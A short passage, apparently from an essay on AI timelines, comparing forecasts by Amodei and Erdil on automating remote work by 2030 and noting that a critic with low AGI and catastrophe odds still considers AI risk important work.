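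Amodei and Erdil also disagree widely. Erdil's median date for automating remote work, combined with the spreads used earlier for sceptics' dates, implies only a 3% to 8% chance that it happens by the end of 2030. Amodei was almost certain that his "country of geniuses" would exist by then.

People who disagree this much about dates sometimes agree about what to do. Marcus Abramovitch, another of Colbourn's critics, thought the chance of AGI in 2026 was below 10%, and so was the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived. He still considered AI risk one of the most important things to work on.
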